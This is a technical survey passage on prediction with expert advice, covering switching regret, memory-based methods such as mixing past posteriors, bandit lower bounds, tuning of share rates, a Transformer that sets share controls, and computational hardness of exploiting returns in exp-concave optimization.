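Warmuth and Koolen (2014), in *Open Problem*, asked whether a learner could avoid this waste when the best expert changes. They considered data in which the losses within each segment are drawn from a fixed distribution and one expert is better on average than the rest. They wanted a simple, efficient algorithm that does well on such data and keeps its worst-case guarantee on all other data. Algorithms of this kind already existed for a single best expert. They called the case in which the comparison sequence stays within a small pool, as in Freund's problem, "particular intriguing".

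Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, solved the problem without memory. Their algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, has no learning rate to set. Its regret against an expert is at most about √(AD), where A is a logarithmic term and D is the absolute difference between the learner's loss and the expert's, summed over all rounds. In the worst case D is close to T, which gives the usual √T growth.

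On easy data D stays small. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the best expert leads by g on average, and in a given round the learner has a fraction x of its weight on other experts. That round adds at least gx to the expected regret and at most x to D. Over the whole run, D is at most the regret divided by g. Substituting this into √(AD) shows that the regret is at most A/g, so it no longer grows as √T.

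A version for changing experts adds a new copy of every expert in each round. Luo and Schapire note that an earlier solution needed to know the number of segments and had a weaker bound for random losses. However, their own bound still includes ln n for every segment, even those that return to an old expert.

### Ranking the experts and deciding when to trust them

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory*, added memory by combining algorithms that have none. A main learner keeps a weight vᵢ for each of the n experts and does not need to track switches. Each expert also has its own small learner, which chooses between trusting the expert and ignoring it. The probability zᵢ that this small learner assigns to trusting the expert can change quickly.

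In each round, the combined learner does the following:

1. It gives expert i a weight wᵢ proportional to vᵢzᵢ, and uses these weights to pick an expert at random.
2. It sees all the losses and computes dᵢ, its own expected loss minus that of expert i. This is positive if the expert did better.
3. It gives the main learner a loss of −zᵢdᵢ for expert i.
4. It gives expert i's two-action learner a loss of 0 for ignoring the expert and 5η − dᵢ for trusting it, where η is a learning rate.

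The table shows one round with η = 0.02. Expert A led earlier, and expert B leads now.

| Expert | v | z | w | Expert's loss | d | Loss given to main learner | Loss for trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.8 | −0.457 | 0.046 | 0.557 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.643 | 0.2 | 0.143 | −0.129 | −0.043 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.5 | −0.157 | 0.079 | 0.257 |

A did worst in this round, but trust in A is only 0.1, so the main learner receives a loss of only 0.046 for it. A's main weight therefore hardly falls, and v serves as the memory. An ignored expert resembles a sleeping specialist, except that here an algorithm learns when to ignore it and can ignore it partially.

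When A becomes good again, only its two-action learner has to adjust. That learner needs only an ordinary guarantee against switching comparators, which Fixed Share provides, and its regret does not depend on n because it has just two actions. The main learner has to find A among the n experts only once.

### Why the two costs separate

The proof adds two inequalities for each expert i in the pool. The first uses the fact that the main learner's average loss, weighted by v, is always zero, as the table confirms: 0.5 × 0.046 − 0.3 × 0.129 + 0.2 × 0.079 = 0. Its regret against expert i is therefore the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the run, and an ordinary guarantee gives

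Σ zᵢdᵢ ≤ (C ln n)/η + 2η Σ zᵢ

where C is a constant. The second inequality compares the two-action learner with the ideal choice, which is to trust expert i exactly when the comparison sequence uses it. Let Tᵢ be the number of those rounds, and let cᵢ be the number of stretches into which they divide the run, counting both the trusted and the ignored ones. Then

Σ dᵢ over the rounds that use i ≤ Σ zᵢdᵢ + (C cᵢ ln T)/η + 8ηTᵢ − 2η Σ zᵢ

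Adding the two cancels the terms with zᵢ, which is the purpose of the 5η in the loss for trusting. Without it, each expert would also contribute for the rounds in which other experts lead, and the final bound would be √m times higher.

Over the whole pool, the Tᵢ sum to T and the cᵢ sum to 2k + m. For the sequence 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 3, expert 3 has three stretches (trust, ignore, trust) and so does expert 7 (ignore, trust, ignore). As with sleeping specialists, each switch counts twice. The total is

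regret ≤ (C/η)(m ln n + (2k + m) ln T) + 8ηT

so ln n appears once per expert and ln T once per stretch. With the best η, which depends on k and m, the regret is of order √(T((k + 1) ln T + m ln n)).

Zheng and colleagues interpret the two terms by imagining a learner that knows when the switches happen and which segments share an expert. This learner could run one copy of exponential weights for each expert in the pool, with regret of order √(Tm ln n). The other term, of order √(Tk ln T), is the extra regret from not having this information.

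For mixing past posteriors (MPP), the corresponding bound is slightly better, of order √(T((k + 1) ln(mT/(k + 1)) + m ln(n/m))). Ignoring constant factors, with a thousand experts, 10,000 rounds, ten switches and a pool of three, the formulas give about 1,330 for an ordinary switching algorithm, 1,100 for the reduction and 1,020 for MPP. Robinson and Herbster also describe the reduction's bound as slightly worse than the 2002 bound. The reduction has the advantage of letting a designer choose from several algorithms for each part.

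### Memory on easy data

Zheng and colleagues used this freedom to solve the case that Warmuth and Koolen had singled out. They assume that whenever the comparison sequence uses expert i, that expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least a gap gᵢ.

They made two changes to the reduction. First, the loss for trusting an expert becomes 5η|dᵢ| − dᵢ, so the bound depends on the sum of |dᵢ| instead of the number of rounds, as in Luo and Schapire's analysis. The best learning rate η then differs between experts and is unknown in advance. Second, the learner therefore makes several copies of each expert, each with twice the learning rate of the one before. Five copies, with rates from 0.01 to 0.16, are enough for 10,000 rounds.

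The resulting algorithm needs to know T, but not k, m or the gaps. In the worst case its bound is of the same order as before, except that ln n becomes ln(n ln T). On data with gaps, the regret is of order

Σᵢ (cᵢ ln T + ln(n ln T))/gᵢ

where the sum runs over the pool. Luo and Schapire's algorithm has ln n in every one of the cᵢ stretches.

The logarithmic bound is lower than the worst-case bound only in long runs. In the same example, with every gap equal to 0.2 and constants left out, it is about 1,200 after 10,000 rounds, no better than the worst-case bound. After a million rounds it is about 1,700, compared with 13,400 for the worst-case bound and 2,700 for Luo and Schapire's logarithmic bound.

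In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues show that a version of MPP with a decreasing learning rate has logarithmic regret on these data, as the two-layer construction does. But it needs k and m as inputs, and its bound divides everything by the smallest gap in the pool. If two experts have gaps of 0.2 and a third has a gap of 0.02, the bound uses 0.02 for all three.

### Seeing only one loss per round

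All these learners see every expert's loss. In the multi-armed bandit problem, the learner picks one expert per round and sees only that expert's loss. For example, a shop that recommends one product to each visitor never finds out how that visitor would have responded to another.

Standard bandit algorithms estimate the missing losses. If the learner picks an expert with probability 0.01 and sees a loss of 0.5, it records 0.5/0.01 = 50 for that expert. It records zero for every expert it didn't pick. The estimates are right on average but vary widely. As a result, the best possible worst-case regret against a single expert grows as √(nT) instead of √(T ln n). For a thousand experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3,160 instead of 263.

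With k switches, ordinary bandit algorithms have regret of order √(nT(k + 1) ln(nT)). Zheng and colleagues point out that existing memory methods would change this to √(nT((k + 1) ln T + m ln n)), which they consider a negligible improvement. Memory changes only the logarithms and leaves the factor n. These bounds also exceed the largest possible loss unless n is smaller than T. Then ln n is less than ln T, so removing ln n entirely would lower the bound by at most a factor of √2. With full information, there can be far more experts than rounds, so memory can reduce the bound much more.

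A substantial improvement would have to replace n, the number of experts, with something closer to m, the size of the pool. A bandit learner given the pool in advance could ignore all other experts. With a thousand experts and a pool of three, this would reduce its regret by a factor of √(1,000/3) ≈ 18.

### When few losses are non-zero

Zheng and colleagues therefore studied a case in which n matters less. Suppose losses lie between −1 and 1 and at most ρ of them are non-zero in any round, as when only a few of a thousand advertisements would get a click. Earlier work had shown that the regret against a single best expert is then of order √(ρT ln n) + n ln T, so n no longer multiplies T.

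Zheng and colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee a similar bound for each segment when the best expert changes. Even with only two non-zero losses per round, every bandit algorithm has regret of order at least √(nkT) on some data.

For example, suppose there are 101 experts and 20,000 rounds, and the first expert has loss −1/2 in each round while the others have loss 0. Each time the learner tries another expert, it loses 1/2 compared with the first. If it does this at least 1,000 times on average, its expected regret is at least 500. Otherwise, at least one of the other 100 experts is picked at most ten times on average. In at least one of the 20 stretches of 1,000 rounds, the learner then picks that expert at most half a time on average, so with probability at least one half it never does. An adversary can lower that expert's loss to −1 for that stretch. The learner can't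 see the change until it picks the expert, so the same probability applies and its expected regret is at least 1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 250.

The same result applies to contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information before each choice and competes with a set of rules for using it. If the information is the round number, each comparison sequence is one such rule, so having few non-zero losses cannot improve the worst-case regret there either.

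The proof does not rule out gains from memory, because it may need a new good expert in each part of the run. For a small pool, Zheng and colleagues adapted their two-layer method and obtained regret of order

(ρ(k + 1))^(1/3) (mT)^(2/3) + m√(ρT ln n) + m n³ ln T

Here the two-action learners use estimated losses and never let trust fall below a fixed minimum. A higher minimum lets old experts recover sooner but gives them more weight while they are doing badly. Balancing these effects gives the power 2/3.

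If ρ and m are constant, k grows as T^0.7 and n as T^0.3, this bound grows as T^0.9 ln T. At the same growth rates, no algorithm can keep its regret below a constant fraction of T against comparison sequences with unlimited pools. Memory can therefore, in principle, make sublinear regret possible where it otherwise would not be. In practice, the n³ term seriously limits the bound, because the proof gives it a constant of about 200. With 100 experts and a pool of three, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for roughly the first seven billion rounds.

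Random losses help a bandit learner less than one with full information. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier work rules out logarithmic regret after even one switch. To achieve logarithmic regret, a bandit learner must rarely pick experts that look worse, so it may not notice when one of them becomes the best.

### Later bandit results

In *Non-stationary Bandits and Meta-Learning with a Small Set of Optimal Arms* (2022), Azizi, György and colleagues dropped the requirement that few losses be non-zero, but assumed that each expert's average reward stays fixed within a segment. Their method divides the run into blocks, chooses a small subset of experts for each block and runs an ordinary switching algorithm on that subset alone. It gradually learns from the rewards which subset works best.

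With frequent switches and a small pool, the regret is of order m√(m(k + 1)T) up to logarithmic factors, which is within a factor of m of the best possible. For a pool of three among a thousand experts, this is about a sixth of the ordinary √(n(k + 1)T). With only a few switches, the ordinary bound cannot be improved. The learner must know the number of switches in advance.

Azizi and colleagues could not extend this to arbitrary losses when the switch times are unknown, because they knew of no ordinary switching algorithm with a suitable guarantee. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) appears to supply one. Its algorithm achieves regret of order √(n(k + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors, for every k without knowing k. The losses must be fixed in advance, because earlier work showed that no algorithm can achieve this against an adversary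 that reacts to the learner's choices. Zhang's bound does not improve when the pool is small.

Memory is easier to use when the learner knows where each segment begins. *Online Meta-Learning in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Osadchiy, Levy and Meir, 2022) and *Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandit Algorithms* (Khodak, Osadchiy and colleagues, 2023) study sequences of separate bandit problems with arbitrary losses. Both papers adjust the starting point of a bandit algorithm between problems, and their regret bounds improve when the same few experts are usually best.

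*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (Naghdi and Baheri, 2026) tested memory in simulations with five actions and three recurring reward patterns. Its learner stores what it has learned about each pattern and reloads it when it detects that the pattern has returned. Over 2,000 rounds, its average regret was 57.6, compared with 140.6 for the best method that discards old data. That method restarted every 400 rounds instead of detecting changes, so some of the difference may come from detection rather than memory.

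## Setting the switching rate, and learning where to send weight (1998–2026)

Most bounds for Fixed Share and its successors assume a switching rate α tuned to the number of switches k, which nobody knows until the run ends. Algorithms with a memory also need a waking rate θ. Since 1998 researchers have looked for ways to limit the harm from poorly chosen rates, to learn the rates during the run and, most recently, to predict which expert should receive the shared weight next.

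### What a wrong rate costs

Fixed Share's bound includes ln(1/α) for each switch and ln(1/(1 − α)) for each round without one. The total is smallest at α = k/(T − 1). If the learner uses r times that rate, and both rates are small, the bound rises by about

k (r − 1 − ln r)

For a thousand experts, 10,000 rounds and ten switches, the parts of the bound in nats are as follows.

| α | Identifying the experts | Ten switches | Rounds without a switch | Bound |
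|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (ten times too low) | 76 | 92 | 1 | 169 |
| 0.001 (right) | 76 | 69 | 10 | 155 |
| 0.01 (ten times too high) | 76 | 46 | 100 | 222 |

A learner that is unsure of the switching rate should guess low, because a rate ten times too high adds 67 nats, while one ten times too low adds only 14. For a rate wrong by a factor of a hundred, the increase is about 1,000 nats if it is too high and about 36 if it is too low. Too high a rate takes weight from the leader in every round, so the increase grows in proportion to the rate, whereas too low a rate only slows the learner at each switch, and the increase grows with the logarithm of the error.

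The same formula applies to θ in Share-θ, the two-weight algorithm with a memory, with the number of returns in place of k. With a pool of three experts, eight of the ten switches are returns, so a waking rate ten times too high adds 54 nats and one ten times too low adds 11. For bounded losses, the bound grows only as the square root of these totals. If the learning rate is adjusted to match, the errors in the table raise the bound by about 20% and 4%.

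### Sharing less when losses are small

Herbster and Warmuth's 1998 paper already contained a partial remedy, Variable Share, in which an expert with loss ℓ keeps a fraction (1 − α)^ℓ of its weight. The regret added by sharing is then proportional to the leader's losses rather than to the number of rounds T. The total regret is of order k ln n + k ln(L/k), where L is the total loss of the comparison sequence.

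The good experts in Bousquet and Warmuth's simulations lose 0.0075 per round under square loss, or 75 over 10,000 rounds. With α = 0.01, Fixed Share's sharing step can add 50 to the learner's loss over such a run. Variable Share's can add only 0.4, so setting its rate too high does little harm in this case. Lazy mixing, a related idea, also shares less weight while losses are small.

The learner must still set a rate for Variable Share, and the best value now depends on L as well as k. Variable Share also requires losses of at most one, which rules out log loss. If the leader predicts well but another expert starts to predict slightly better, little weight moves, although the learner also has little to gain from moving it.

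### Trying several rates at once

Monteleoni and Jaakkola proposed in 2003 that the learner treat switching rates as experts. The learner runs several copies of Fixed Share, each with its own switching rate α, and combines their forecasts by Bayes' rule. Its loss exceeds that of the best copy by at most the logarithm of the number of copies.

A coarse set of rates is enough. If each rate is double the one before, the best copy's rate is within a factor of √2 of the ideal, which adds at most 0.07 nats per switch. The fourteen rates 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004 and so on up to 0.8192 cover nearly every case in a run of 10,000 rounds. In the example, the copy with α = 0.0008 has a bound only 0.2 nats above the best possible, and choosing among fourteen copies adds ln 14 = 2.6 nats. The total is 158 nats, compared with 155 if k were known in advance. Running fourteen copies takes fourteen times the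 computation, and choosing the smallest rate requires a rough estimate of T.

A learner can also average over all possible switching rates. This amounts to estimating the rate from each comparison sequence's own past. Koolen and de Rooij call this method universal share. Volf and Willems had introduced it as the "switching method", and Bousquet later proposed it independently. If a sequence has switched s times in t opportunities, the prior can give the next switch a probability of (s + ½)/(t + 1). This adds at most ½ ln(T − 1) + ln 2 compared with the best fixed rate, or 5.3 nats in the example. But the learner can no longer merge all sequences that currently use the same expert, because they may have switched different numbers of times. It has to store a total for every expert and every possible number of switches, so the work per round grows over the run.

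Koolen and de Rooij's run-length model lets the chance of a switch depend on how long the current expert has been in use, instead of assuming a constant rate. It does this through a prior on how long one expert stays best.

### Rates that fall with time

A learner that doesn't know k or T can lower α on a fixed schedule, which takes no extra computation. If α = 1/(t + 1) after round t, the rounds without a switch add at most ln T to the regret in total, because the product of the factors t/(t + 1) is 1/T. Each switch adds at most ln n + ln T. In the example the bound is 177 nats, about 22 nats more than if the learner knew k and T.

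A schedule cannot adjust the rate to the data. By round 10,000 the rate has fallen to 0.0001. If the best expert then starts to change every hundred rounds, locating each switch adds 9.2 nats, compared with about 5.6 for a well-chosen rate.

Koolen and colleagues gave a schedule for circadians, the patterns of waking and sleeping in their Markov prior. Each specialist starts awake with probability 1/2. On entering round t, it stays in its current state, awake or asleep, with probability

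exp(−1/(t ln²(t + 1)))

The chance of a change is about one in 2,100 at round 100 and one in 850,000 at round 10,000. These chances fall so quickly that their sum stays below about 1.3 even in an endless run. A specialist that never changes state therefore adds at most about 1.3 nats, plus ln 2 for its starting state, however long the run lasts. The resulting bound holds for all T, k and m at once:

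regret ≤ m ln(n/m) + 2m + 2k ln T + 4k ln ln(T + 1)

Each switch appears twice, as in the tuned bound.

Koolen and colleagues call this bound "remarkably close" to the one with the best rates, especially when switches are few. With a thousand experts, 10,000 rounds, ten switches and a pool of three, it is 296 nats, compared with 184 for the best rates. Each switch adds 27 nats, rather than about 17. Running every combination of fourteen switching rates and fourteen waking rates would give a bound of about 190 nats but take 196 times the computation.

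### Choosing where the weight goes

All these methods adjust how much weight the learner gives back. It can also choose who receives it. In the general form of the update, the weights for the next round are

w(t + 1) = (1 − ρ) w′(t) + ρq

where w′(t) is the posterior, ρ is the amount to redistribute and q is a set of weights that determines the destination. Both ρ and q may change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far. In Fixed Share ρ is constant and q gives every expert 1/n.

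A switch to expert i adds at most −ln ρ − ln q(i) to the regret under log loss. The argument is the same as for Fixed Share, except that the new expert's weight is at least ρq(i) instead of α/n. The argument uses only the values of ρ and q at the switch, so the bound holds however the learner chose them, as long as it did so before seeing the next outcome.

With equal weights, −ln q(i) is ln n, or 6.9 nats for a thousand experts. If the learner instead puts half of q on its best guess about the next expert and spreads the other half over all thousand, a switch adds 0.7 nats when the guess is correct and 7.6 when it is wrong. The total is lower than with equal weights if more than one guess in ten is correct.

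Mixing past posteriors works this way, using an average of earlier posteriors as q. This amounts to guessing that the next expert will be one that has done well before. Share-θ uses its memory vector v as q. Neither method accounts for other patterns, such as an expert that usually follows another particular expert, or one whose recent losses have been falling.

The learner would save even more if it could raise ρ to 1/2 just before each of the ten switches and keep it at 0.0001 otherwise. The part of the bound for locating the switches would then fall from 79 nats to about 8. However, the learner would have to raise ρ before the new expert's first good round. If it reacts a few rounds late, it gets the low bound only against a sequence of experts that also switches late.

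### A Transformer that sets the controls

In *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, Hu (2026) trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to choose ρ and q rather than to predict the outcome. After each round, the network receives a summary of every expert's recent losses, compares the experts with one another and outputs ρ and q for the next update.

For each completed training run, Hu used dynamic programming to find the best sequence of experts with a limited number of switches. The network learned to predict at every round whether this sequence was about to switch, which determines ρ, and which expert it would use next, which determines q. Both quantities appear in the bound, but the training targets match it only loosely. In a run of 600 rounds with ten switches, the correct next expert is the current one in 589 of 599 cases, while the bound depends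 on −ln q(i) mainly at the ten switches.

Hu tested the trained network on seven kinds of artificial data, with 32 experts, 600 rounds and 20 sequences of each kind. The table gives the average regret against the best switching sequence, for losses between 0 and 1. The third method is the general update with ρ and q set by a heuristic.

| Data | Exponential weights | Fixed Share | Heuristic controls | Transformer |
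|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 25.70 | 19.58 | 19.38 | 18.93 |
| Drift | 23.71 | 19.59 | 19.09 | 18.64 |
| Hetero | 28.95 | 21.36 | 21.16 | 20.73 |
| Heavy-tailed | 27.04 | 21.82 | 21.69 | 21.17 |
| Mix | 23.09 | 19.55 | 19.52 | 19.39 |
| Predictive | 21.04 | 16.86 | 16.63 | 16.14 |
| Adversarial | 31.31 | 21.39 | 21.19 | 20.64 |

The Transformer has the lowest average regret in all seven families, and in six of them it beats Fixed Share on all 20 sequences. But Fixed Share already cuts the regret of exponential weights by 15% to 32%, and the Transformer reduces the remaining regret by only 1% to 5%.

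The advantage grew with the number of experts, as the bound suggests, because a good guess then replaces a larger ln n. In a separate test that measured regret against the sequence that had generated the data, the Transformer's regret was 2% below Fixed Share's with 64 experts, 4% below with 256 and 6% below with 1,024. ρ rose near changes and q became more concentrated when the next good expert was predictable, roughly as intended. Results on two of the families got worse when Hu fixed ρ or forced q to be uniform.

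The improvement was much larger on real data. Hu used one household's electricity consumption, recorded every ten minutes, and the experts were simple forecasting rules such as moving averages. The figures are regret per round.

| Switches allowed in the comparison sequence | Exponential weights | Fixed Share | Heuristic controls | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0176 | 0.0168 | 0.0081 | 0.0063 |
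| 10 | 0.0193 | 0.0186 | 0.0099 | 0.0080 |
| 20 | 0.0214 | 0.0207 | 0.0120 | 0.0102 |

A learner's own loss is the same in all three rows and only the comparator differs, so the gap between any two methods is constant apart from rounding. Hu takes the stable ranking as evidence against a lucky choice of the number of switches, but the ranking could not have changed between rows. The table therefore contains only one result, from a single run. Most of the improvement over Fixed Share comes from the heuristic controls, which need no neural network.

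Hu kept each method's settings fixed across the tasks in a suite, so Fixed Share could not adapt its rate. The named competitors did not include a mixture of several rates or mixing past posteriors, the obvious rival for using the past to choose where to send weight. It is therefore unclear whether a Transformer does better than these much simpler methods. Training is also slow with many experts, because the time needed to find the best sequence grows in proportion to n, T and the number of switches allowed.

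Hu's regret bound holds for any controls the network outputs, but it doesn't guarantee that those controls are good. The network always mixes a little uniform weight into q, which limits the damage from a wrong guess. Nothing similar keeps ρ away from zero, so a network that strongly predicts no switch can make −ln ρ very large. Under log loss, a learner could guard against this by running ordinary Fixed Share alongside the network and combining the two by Bayes' rule, which adds at most ln 2 to the regret. Hu's bound applies to ordinary regret only if the learning rate stays constant. If the network also varies the learning rate, the bound covers a sum that weights some rounds more than others.

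### Fixed Share in three applications of 2026

People still use the 1998 update that divides the shared weight equally among all experts. Three papers from 2026 apply this version to forecasting and investment, so they test adaptation but not memory.

In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) set the switching rate to α = 1/(2L), where L is the number of rounds over which the learner should keep up with the best expert. They wanted intervals that contain the next value 90% of the time and are as narrow as possible. Their experts are 343 controllers that adjust the interval in response to hits and misses, some quickly and some slowly. They derive the rate by minimizing a simplified form of the regret bound. Jun and Ohn also recommend a rate of order 1/L. The exact bound is smallest at 1/(L + 1), but using half that rate adds only about 0.2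 to the logarithmic part.

With L equal to one week, the rule gave α = 0.003 for hourly bicycle rentals in Washington and 0.0007 for electricity demand in the Chinese city of Ordos, recorded every 15 minutes. The intervals were narrower than those of a single standard controller, by 4.8% to 6.6% on the bicycle data and 1.7% to 3.3% on the electricity data, with coverage still close to 90%. Results were mixed against two existing methods that combine several adaptation speeds. Liu and colleagues ran each data set with four forecasting methods. Giving all 343 controllers equal weight throughout, which is Fixed Share with α = 1, produced wider intervals than the single controller in seven of the eight cases, so the learned weights do matter. After an abrupt change in simulated data, however, coverage dropped somewhat further with Fixed Share than with the single controller.

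Liu and Hsieh (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management*, use Fixed Share to choose how much price history an investor should consider. Each expert builds a portfolio from a different window of recent days, ranging from 5 to 126. Moving weight between experts requires trades, and Liu and Hsieh include the cost of these trades in the regret. Sharing itself causes trades in every round, so the best α is lower than k/(T − 1).

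They did not estimate k from the data. They used a formula that grows slightly more slowly than T/(ln T × ln ln T), which allows at most 59 switches in 750 trading days. In a simulated market with one change halfway through, Fixed Share moved to the new best window faster than exponential weights. On real prices it earned less:

| Stocks | Period | Exponential weights | Fixed Share | Best single window, in hindsight |
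|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 2021–2024 | 21% | 18% | 98% |
| S&P 500 | 2020–2026 | 567% | 461% | 1,913% |

The S&P 500 returns are probably inflated for every method, because the sample excludes companies that joined or left the index. Both learners kept nearly equal weights on all eight windows in both samples, so they hardly learned which window was best. A likely reason is that the learning rate was chosen for the worst case, while daily differences between such portfolios are small.

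In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used data better suited to the method. They combined three forecasts of British consumer prices: one based on past inflation alone, one on 36 economic series, and one on about 90,000 individual shop prices a month. They forecast up to 24 months ahead, so they used Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev's variant of Fixed Share, which allows for the delay before a forecast can be scored.

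Before 2020, the forecast from past inflation was better than the one from shop prices at every horizon. Once inflation became volatile, the forecast from shop prices was better at nearly every horizon. The combination did about as well as the forecast from past inflation before 2020 and better than it at all 24 horizons afterwards. The weight on shop prices peaked in 2023.

Chen and colleagues included a forecast only if a statistical test found some period in which it beat the others, because every extra expert raises the regret bound. But going from two experts to three adds only ln(3/2) ≈ 0.4 per segment to the logarithmic part of the bound, a small increase if the third forecast is ever much better. The data contain one major regime change, so they show that the learner can move to a new leader, but not how well it would return to the old one.

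## Limits of memory with continuous decisions and noisy data (2024–2026)

Most of the memory methods so far require a list of experts whose predictions the learner can look up. Many problems have no such list. For example, an investor can divide money between stocks in infinitely many ways, and someone tracking a changing average has only noisy measurements. Two papers from October 2026 examine what memory can achieve in these cases. With continuous decisions, memory could greatly reduce regret for some losses, but probably only with an impractical amount of computation. With noisy data, memory works as long as changes are not too frequent and the learner limits the damage from errors in what it has stored.

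### Regret on every interval

In each round of online convex optimization, the learner chooses a point x, such as a vector of d regression coefficients, from a convex region of d-dimensional space. It then sees a convex loss function f and incurs loss f(x). The comparison sequence consists of points instead of experts and switches k times among m distinct points.

Researchers usually handle change here through adaptive regret, which Hazan and Seshadhri introduced. It is the learner's largest regret on any interval of rounds, measured against the best fixed point for that interval. Their restarting method, Follow the Leading History, keeps adaptive regret low. A faster version gives each copy of the base learner a limited lifetime. A copy that starts in round 13 lasts five more rounds, one that starts in round 12 lasts 17, and one that starts in round 4,096 lasts 16,385. At round 10,000, only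 about 30 copies are running.

If the adaptive regret is at most A, the regret against a sequence with k switches is at most (k + 1)A, because the sequence stays at one point in each of its k + 1 segments. The learner does not need to know k or the switch times. However, the bound does not depend on m. A learner that relearns the right point in every segment can have the same adaptive regret as one that remembers it, so adding up adaptive regret over segments cannot give a smaller bound when the sequence returns to earlier points.

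### What it takes to learn one point

When an old point returns, how much regret a learner could save by remembering it depends on the regret from learning a single point, which varies with the shape of the losses. For general convex losses, including linear ones, the regret from learning a single point grows as √T.

A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, as the squared distance to a target does. For these losses, the regret grows only as ln T in any dimension.

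Exp-concave losses lie in between. A loss f is exp-concave if e^(−f(x)/c) is a concave function of x for some constant c > 0. Such a loss is mixable, and the learner can merge several points by taking their weighted average. Examples are the squared error of linear regression with bounded data and the log loss of an investor who divides money between stocks.

Online Newton Step, the standard algorithm for exp-concave losses, has regret of order d ln T. *A simple, optimal and efficient algorithm for online exp-concave optimization* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) describes this rate as optimal. The factor d arises because an exp-concave loss may curve in only one direction. A loss such as (x₃ − 1)² gives no information about the other coordinates, so the learner may have to learn them one at a time.

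With restarts, the learner incurs this factor again in every segment, so its total regret is of order dk up to logarithmic factors. Newer methods improve the logarithmic factors, but each segment still adds a term proportional to d. For example, *Logarithmic Switching Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains a regret bound of d times the sum of ln² L over the segment lengths L.

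*From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses that result to improve the bounds for a comparator that drifts instead of jumping. The proof replaces the drifting point with a random one that rarely moves but whose average position matches it. The resulting regret grows as d^(2/3), compared with d in the Fixed Share analysis by Zhang and colleagues. This analysis also makes no use of returns.

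### A grid with too many experts

In principle, a learner can avoid a regret term of order d for every segment by covering the region with a fine grid, treating each grid point as an expert and running mixing past posteriors (MPP). If the grid spacing is about 1/T, moving each comparison point to a nearby grid point adds at most 1 to the total loss, and it creates no new switches or distinct points. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order d ln T. MPP's bound includes this logarithm only once for each distinct point, so the regret is of order md + k, up to logarithmic factors.

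For two points in 100 dimensions with 100 switches, for example, md + k is 300 and dk is 10,000. But the grid is far too big to use. In a ball of radius 1, with 10,000 rounds and losses whose slope is at most 1/2, the standard estimate allows about 20,000 grid points per dimension, or about 10^43 points in ten dimensions.

Assos and colleagues showed that, if a conjecture about hidden patterns in random data is true, no algorithm can reach the lower rate in polynomial time, even with only two distinct points. Polynomial time here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of T, m, k and d.

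### Hiding a clique in the losses

The conjecture concerns a hypergraph, a set of vertices with connections that can each join more than two of them. Suppose there are N vertices, and a fair coin toss decides whether to connect each group of four. Someone may then secretly choose q vertices and connect every group of four among them, which makes them a planted clique. An exhaustive search would reveal it, because random connections alone produce only much smaller cliques. Under the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether there is a planted clique if q is smaller than √N by a factor of a fixed power of N.

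Assos and colleagues turn the hypergraph into a prediction problem. They divide the vertices into four sets. Each choice of one vertex from the first set and one from the second defines a block of rounds, and each choice of one from the third and one from the fourth defines a round within that block. The third set has d vertices, one for each coordinate of the learner's point. The outcome Y is +1 if the round's four vertices are connected and −1 otherwise. The loss is (x_ℓ − Y)²/8, where ℓ is the coordinate for the round's vertex from the third set, so in each round the learner uses one coordinate to predict a coin toss.

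Without a planted clique, every toss is fair, and the learner can do no better on average than to choose zero for every coordinate. With a planted clique, some coordinates are biased in some blocks. If the first three vertices of a round belong to the clique, the outcome is +1 whenever the fourth does too. The comparator moves to a slightly positive value on the clique's coordinates in the biased blocks and returns to zero in all others. It uses only two points, but may switch twice for every biased block.

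Suppose a million vertices are split into four equal sets, and a 500-vertex clique has 125 vertices in each set. Then 125² = 15,625 blocks are biased. A biased coordinate is +1 with probability 0.50025, so the bias is not clear from any single block. Over the whole run, however, the comparator's loss is about 11,400 lower than the loss from always choosing zero.

A learner whose expected regret is at most a quarter of this amount must beat zero by about 8,600 on average. Without a clique, the tosses are fair, and the probability of beating zero by 20 is at most e^(−20), or about two in a billion. Running the learner and checking its total loss would therefore reveal whether there is a clique. If the learner makes random choices, averaging the loss over several runs makes the test reliable.

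As the hypergraph grows, with q just below √N and d = q², the number of switches grows as q² and the comparator's advantage grows almost as q³. A polynomial-time learner's regret must therefore grow almost as fast as q³, which is k√d. MPP on a grid has regret that grows only as q², up to logarithmic factors, so it would detect the clique, but it would take exponential time.

Assos and colleagues extend this to other relationships between k and d by using connections among more than four vertices. No polynomial-time learner can improve on k√d by a fixed power of d. The k√d rate exceeds md + k whenever k grows faster than √d. In the example with 100 dimensions and 100 switches, k√d is 1,000, compared with 300 for the grid and 10,000 for known efficient methods. These figures omit constants and logarithms, so they show how the rates compare, not actual losses.

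The hard cases are also very long. The one with a million vertices would take about 4 × 10^21 rounds, so the theorem does not rule out useful savings on ordinary data. The central idea of the reduction came from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra after one of the authors prompted it. The model's first bound was weaker, and the authors strengthened it through further work with the model.

### Why the other losses gain little

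For the other two classes, efficient methods without memory already achieve the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors. The table assumes that m is constant and at least 2.

| Loss | Best possible regret, ignoring computing time | Known efficient methods | Limit for polynomial-time methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| General convex | √(kT) | √(kT) | no further limit |
| Strongly convex | k | k | no further limit |
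| Exp-concave | d + k | dk | about k√d, if the conjecture holds |

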